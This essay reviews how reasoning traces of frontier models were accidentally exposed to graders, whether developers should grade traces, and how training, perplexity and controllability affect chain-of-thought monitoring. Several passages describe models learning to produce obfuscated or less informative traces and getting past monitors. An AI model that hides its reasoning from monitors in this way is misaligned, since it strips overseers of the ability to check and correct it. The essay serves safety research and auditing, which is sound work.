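According to a description quoted by a commenter on the post, the error affected only three areas: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and technology problems. Agents typically do the first two kinds of work, so agent traces may have received more of the pressure than the overall 8% suggests.

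Redwood Research criticises Anthropic's processes more than the damage to these models. Anthropic's risk reports rely little on being able to monitor traces, so protecting the traces had not been a top priority. An exposure like this matters more once a developer cites traces as evidence that a model is safe.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He thinks Claude distinguishes only weakly between its trace and its output, and sometimes reasons in the output, so training that improves the output would also shape the trace. This is an informed guess rather than a measurement, but if he is right, most of the training pressure on the trace would remain even if a developer fixed every exposed grader.

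### Should developers grade traces?

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's public advice from March 2025 that developers should not apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the traces of frontier reasoning models, because pressure on how a trace looks may change the trace without changing the behaviour. OpenAI presented this advice as provisional and hoped that later research would find a way to train traces without this drawback.

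Anthropic's position has to be inferred from its disclosures. It apparently had no settled rule when it trained Opus 4, but it described the later exposures as technical errors, which implies that it now means to avoid them. For Google DeepMind, the closest thing to a statement is a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025). Its many authors include Shane Legg, Anca Dragan and other Google DeepMind researchers, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but it leaves them free to weigh monitorability against other goals and doesn't establish what Google DeepMind does in its own training runs.

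One reason to train the traces anyway is that their point of view may affect how robust the assistant's character is. The forum post *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness* builds on the blogger nostalgebraist's observation that Claude's traces tend to read as if the assistant were thinking, while those of OpenAI's models often read as if a detached planner were working out what the assistant ought to say. When training rewards a model for refusing to help with a fraud, it may strengthen the assistant's honest motives if the trace reasons from the assistant's own point of view. If the trace predicts what a good assistant would do, the same reward may strengthen the model's ability to predict approved behaviour instead. Strengthening the motives seems more likely to produce a character that holds up in unfamiliar situations.

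If that is true, a developer who relies on character training has an incentive to make the trace sound like the assistant, by rewarding that directly or by fine-tuning on examples. The post predicts this pressure but doesn't recommend giving in to it. When its author raised the argument with people at OpenAI, they replied that the character of GPT models is fairly robust even with a detached planner. The author answers that Claude's character seems more robust still, and that future models will need much stronger characters than today's. Neither side offers measurements, and the author admits that Claude's character could be more robust simply because Anthropic is better at training it.

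A gentler option is to train the character only on outputs without traces and hope that it carries over to the traces. The author doubts this would help. OpenAI probably does something similar, and little of its models' character appears in their traces. If the character did carry over fully, the traces would change as much as under direct training, with the same risks.

Even if the character argument is correct, a consistent trace isn't necessarily faithful. If training made the trace and the output agree, their agreement would be weaker evidence of how the model chose.

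A second argument for grading traces is that they can change even when they aren't graded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that traces can become less informative even when the judge sees only outputs. A model that learns to produce acceptable-looking outputs may learn to do the same in its traces. Traces also come before outputs, so if acceptable-looking traces tend to lead to acceptable outputs, training will reinforce both. Basic GRPO, for example, reinforces each successful attempt as a whole, including its trace. The results of Anwar and colleagues described earlier also support this argument.

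Developers also fine-tune new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on the old models' habits. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than OpenAI's accident, and warns against focusing too much on keeping traces out of the reward.

This second argument shows that a ban on grading traces is not enough to keep them informative, but it doesn't show that grading them would help. If some pressure already leaks into the trace, a judge who scores its appearance adds more. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* offers two ways to reduce the leak, which together gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Those methods seem better to try first. The objection to grading is strongest for judges who score how a trace reads. It is weaker for objectives that reward informative traces, although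 these have been tested only in small trials so far.

### Changes that start before preference training

Some influences on a reasoning trace act before any grader is used. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It measures two proxies for monitorability rather than monitorability itself. One is how well a model reasons without writing a trace. The other is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about how to write its trace.

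For pretraining, the relevant quantity is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and this ability, and asks all frontier developers to publish how the two relate in their own models. One architecture draganover mentions is the looped transformer, which passes text through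 the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a word.

This is awkward for developers because pretraining consists of reducing perplexity, so they can't stop doing it the way they can stop showing traces to a grader. Without a trace, models can now do tasks that take a human three minutes. If that grew to thirty minutes, outcome rewards would favour written reasoning on far fewer tasks.

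Findings on controllability have changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities tested whether models could control what appears in their traces, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid "XOR", wrote in its trace that it had used the word, then used it four more times. In that study, reinforcement learning with automatic checks reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make traces more controllable. Both findings may be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards, but the earlier result no longer supports the hope that more reinforcement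 learning will keep traces out of a model's control.

The March results also bear on the accidental grading of traces. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had some of its traces graded, controlled 0.3% of traces 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which isn't on the list of affected models, controlled 0.2%, so the grading didn't produce a large change in this respect either. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can stop making unprompted remarks in its trace without getting better at following instructions about the trace.

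OpenAI concludes from the two proxies together that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Financial Express reports that OpenAI's tests already found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI rightly calls the proxies imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past a monitor in some tests, and the researchers say that such control doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

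Developers can make a model easier to monitor by using more computation on its reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer traces are easier to monitor, and that monitors that read only actions and outputs do much worse than those that also read the trace. A smaller model that writes a long trace can sometimes match a larger one that writes a short trace. But longer traces make users wait, and they add costs for a company that answers millions of requests.

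### Checking a company's account

Outsiders can take a company's admission of error more or less at face value, since it has little reason to invent one, but they have more reason to question its finding that the error did no harm. Redwood Research judges OpenAI's report very reasonable if the reader assumes that the missing information would support OpenAI, somewhat weaker if the reader ignores every claim made without evidence, and not convincing at all if the reader suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people.

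After reading an early version of an outside review, OpenAI improved the report by adding answers to the reviewer's most important questions. The report still doesn't give the average difference between the scores of graders with and without the trace, divided by the spread in rewards. This number would show how much of the reward the trace could explain, without revealing how much computation OpenAI had used.

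Silence from a company is even harder to interpret. In its post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its reasoning traces out of training. OpenAI later disclosed that graders had been exposed to the traces. Redwood's researchers know this subject well and had heard about OpenAI's efforts, but they had no way to discover the problem from outside.

The check is fairly simple with access to the training system. The same post suggests changing only the trace in a sample of trajectories and seeing whether the reward changes. This is an intervention test on the grader instead of the model. Reading exactly what the graders received would also work. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. The post's guess is that noticing Anthropic's larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and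 that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. The smaller error occurred at a rate below 0.01%, so a sample of 100 would reveal it at most about 1% of the time. The post therefore suggests that auditors look especially closely at the final stage of training, where the affected samples were concentrated.
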